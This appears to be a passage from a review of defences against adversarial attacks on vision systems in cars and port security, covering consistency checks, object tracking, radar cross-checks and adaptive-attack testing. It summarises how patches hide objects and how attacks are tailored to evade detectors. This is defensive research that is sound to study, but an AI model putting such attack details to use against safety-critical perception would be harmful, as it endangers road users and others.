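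Comparing the outputs of two networks on the same image can also reveal an attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the object outlines from a segmentation network. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The method flags the image if the consistency score is low. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes that have a match and the share of outlines that do. With ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

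Surprisingly, the best pairs of networks, with an AUROC of 0.999, had similar designs. An attack on one network often disrupted a similar one too, but it produced different false objects in each, so their outputs disagreed strongly. The members of the driving planner ensembles, in contrast, could make the same error.

Chen and colleagues then built an attack that tried to make the two outputs wrong but consistent with each other. It raised the average consistency score to 0.52, from 0.1 when the attack targeted only the object detector. Unaltered images averaged 0.91. The AUROC against this attack was still 0.95, but an anomaly detector with that AUROC could raise many false alarms in an hour of video.

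### Objects that suddenly disappear

The checks on labels don't help when an attack makes the detector miss an object completely, because there is no label to check. *AdROD*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), uses the object's history instead. Objects usually leave the picture gradually, by shrinking, passing behind something or reaching the edge. When a stop sign has a misleading patch on it, the detector tends to spot it from far away and then lose it abruptly as the car approaches.

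AdROD's lighter mode tracks each object and predicts where it should appear next. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system generates up to ten random variants of the object detector and runs them one at a time until one detects the object again. The attacker may know how AdROD generates the variants but not which ones it will use, so a single patch would have to work against many of them. A second mode runs ten variants on every frame. It is more robust, but on a small in-car computer it processes only 5.4 frames a second, compared with 68.7 for the lighter mode when there is no attack.

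In an outdoor test, a printed patch hid a stop sign from an ordinary detector in every frame between eight and four metres away. Over the whole approach, the patch succeeded in 5.8% of frames against the economical mode and 2.5% against the continuous mode. The defence was less effective on recordings from an independent vehicle-security competition. Two patches there hid the sign from the ordinary detector in 72% and 76% of frames, and the economical mode reduced both figures to about 34%.

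Waiting for three missing frames takes 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres. At five frames a second, the wait takes 0.6 seconds and the car travels 6.7 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the economical mode missed no stops at up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, while the continuous mode missed none. The economical mode can't recover an object that the detector never found.

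Wu and colleagues also tested patches designed by an attacker who knew everything about AdROD except its random numbers. On photographs of stop signs, the patches' success rate against the continuous mode rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. This test used single images, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could avoid triggering the economical mode.

### A sensor beyond the attacker's reach

PercepGuard's basic version measures motion from the same camera images that the attacker has altered. Reifschneider points out that one attack can therefore fool both the object detector and the check, and proposes measuring motion with radar instead. He applies this to protecting ports from remotely controlled boats disguised as fishing or pleasure craft. A camera on shore identifies the type of boat, radar measures its movement, and the system raises an alarm if a boat of that type would rarely approach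 the protected site that fast.

In Reifschneider's tests, patches added digitally to pictures of boats hid the boat from the camera network in up to 29% of attempts, but a boat that appears on radar with no match on camera is a reason for an alarm. A physical disguise avoids this mismatch, so the system has to compare the boat's apparent type with its movement. In simulated direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots by boats that looked like pleasure craft, this comparison flagged 94–95%, while a speed limit for each type flagged 12%. Using both checks, the system also flagged 4.9% of ordinary approaches, and 12.3% of ordinary approaches by real pleasure craft. A boat that moves like the type it imitates can escape detection, but it then takes longer to arrive, which may give the defenders more time.

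These tests used recorded ship-transponder data in place of radar, so they do not include radar's own errors. The principle also applies to cars, because a patch on a vehicle does not change the distance that radar measures. But a second sensor is not enough by itself. Sahu and colleagues disturbed only the cameras, and the driving networks still crashed. When a network merges all its inputs, the altered image can outweigh the correct readings, whereas a separate check compares the image with the other readings before they are merged.

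### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A fair test of a defence requires an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Many defences have failed such tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten detection methods for image classifiers against attacks tailored to them. Five gave no protection, three gave very little, and two worked only on simple datasets. Bulusu and colleagues also noted in their 2020 survey that later attacks had broken many heuristic defences.

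Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although the papers proposing them had tried to test against adaptive attackers. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

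A defense that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. The 72.4% of labels corrected on nuScenes and the AUROC of 0.95 for the two networks are therefore best read as upper limits. Testing is also awkward for defenders, because they have to try hard to break their own work.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the best attack for each image when combining results. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different 20% of images. If the results are reported separately, the defence has a success rate of 80% against each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 40% of images.

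By these standards, the monitor that Sahu and colleagues built has passed only an easy test. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the attacks were all of types it had trained on, and no attacker knew about the monitor. They acknowledge the second limitation and argue that an adaptive attack would require implausibly precise interference with the camera.

Defences with a mathematical proof avoid this contest with attackers, within limits. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which it calls the first provable defence against patches that hide objects. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when a robust classifier finds evidence of an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1%. The proof covers only objects that the method can certify and patches within the assumed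 limits.

### When the observations give nothing away

According to *Illusory Attacks* (2022), some manipulations of an agent's observations can be statistically indistinguishable from normal experience. A monitor that receives only those observations can't detect such a manipulation, however much data or computing power it has. It needs another source of information, such as a sensor the attacker can't influence.

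The alternative is a policy that does limited harm when its observations are wrong. Researchers have trained policies against simulated attackers and computed bounds on how far an altered input can change a decision. Similarly, the taxiing aircraft's controller has a fallback plan that allows for any position error of up to 1.3 metres, whether rain or an attacker caused it.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to a built-in safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and even without an attack, Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route.
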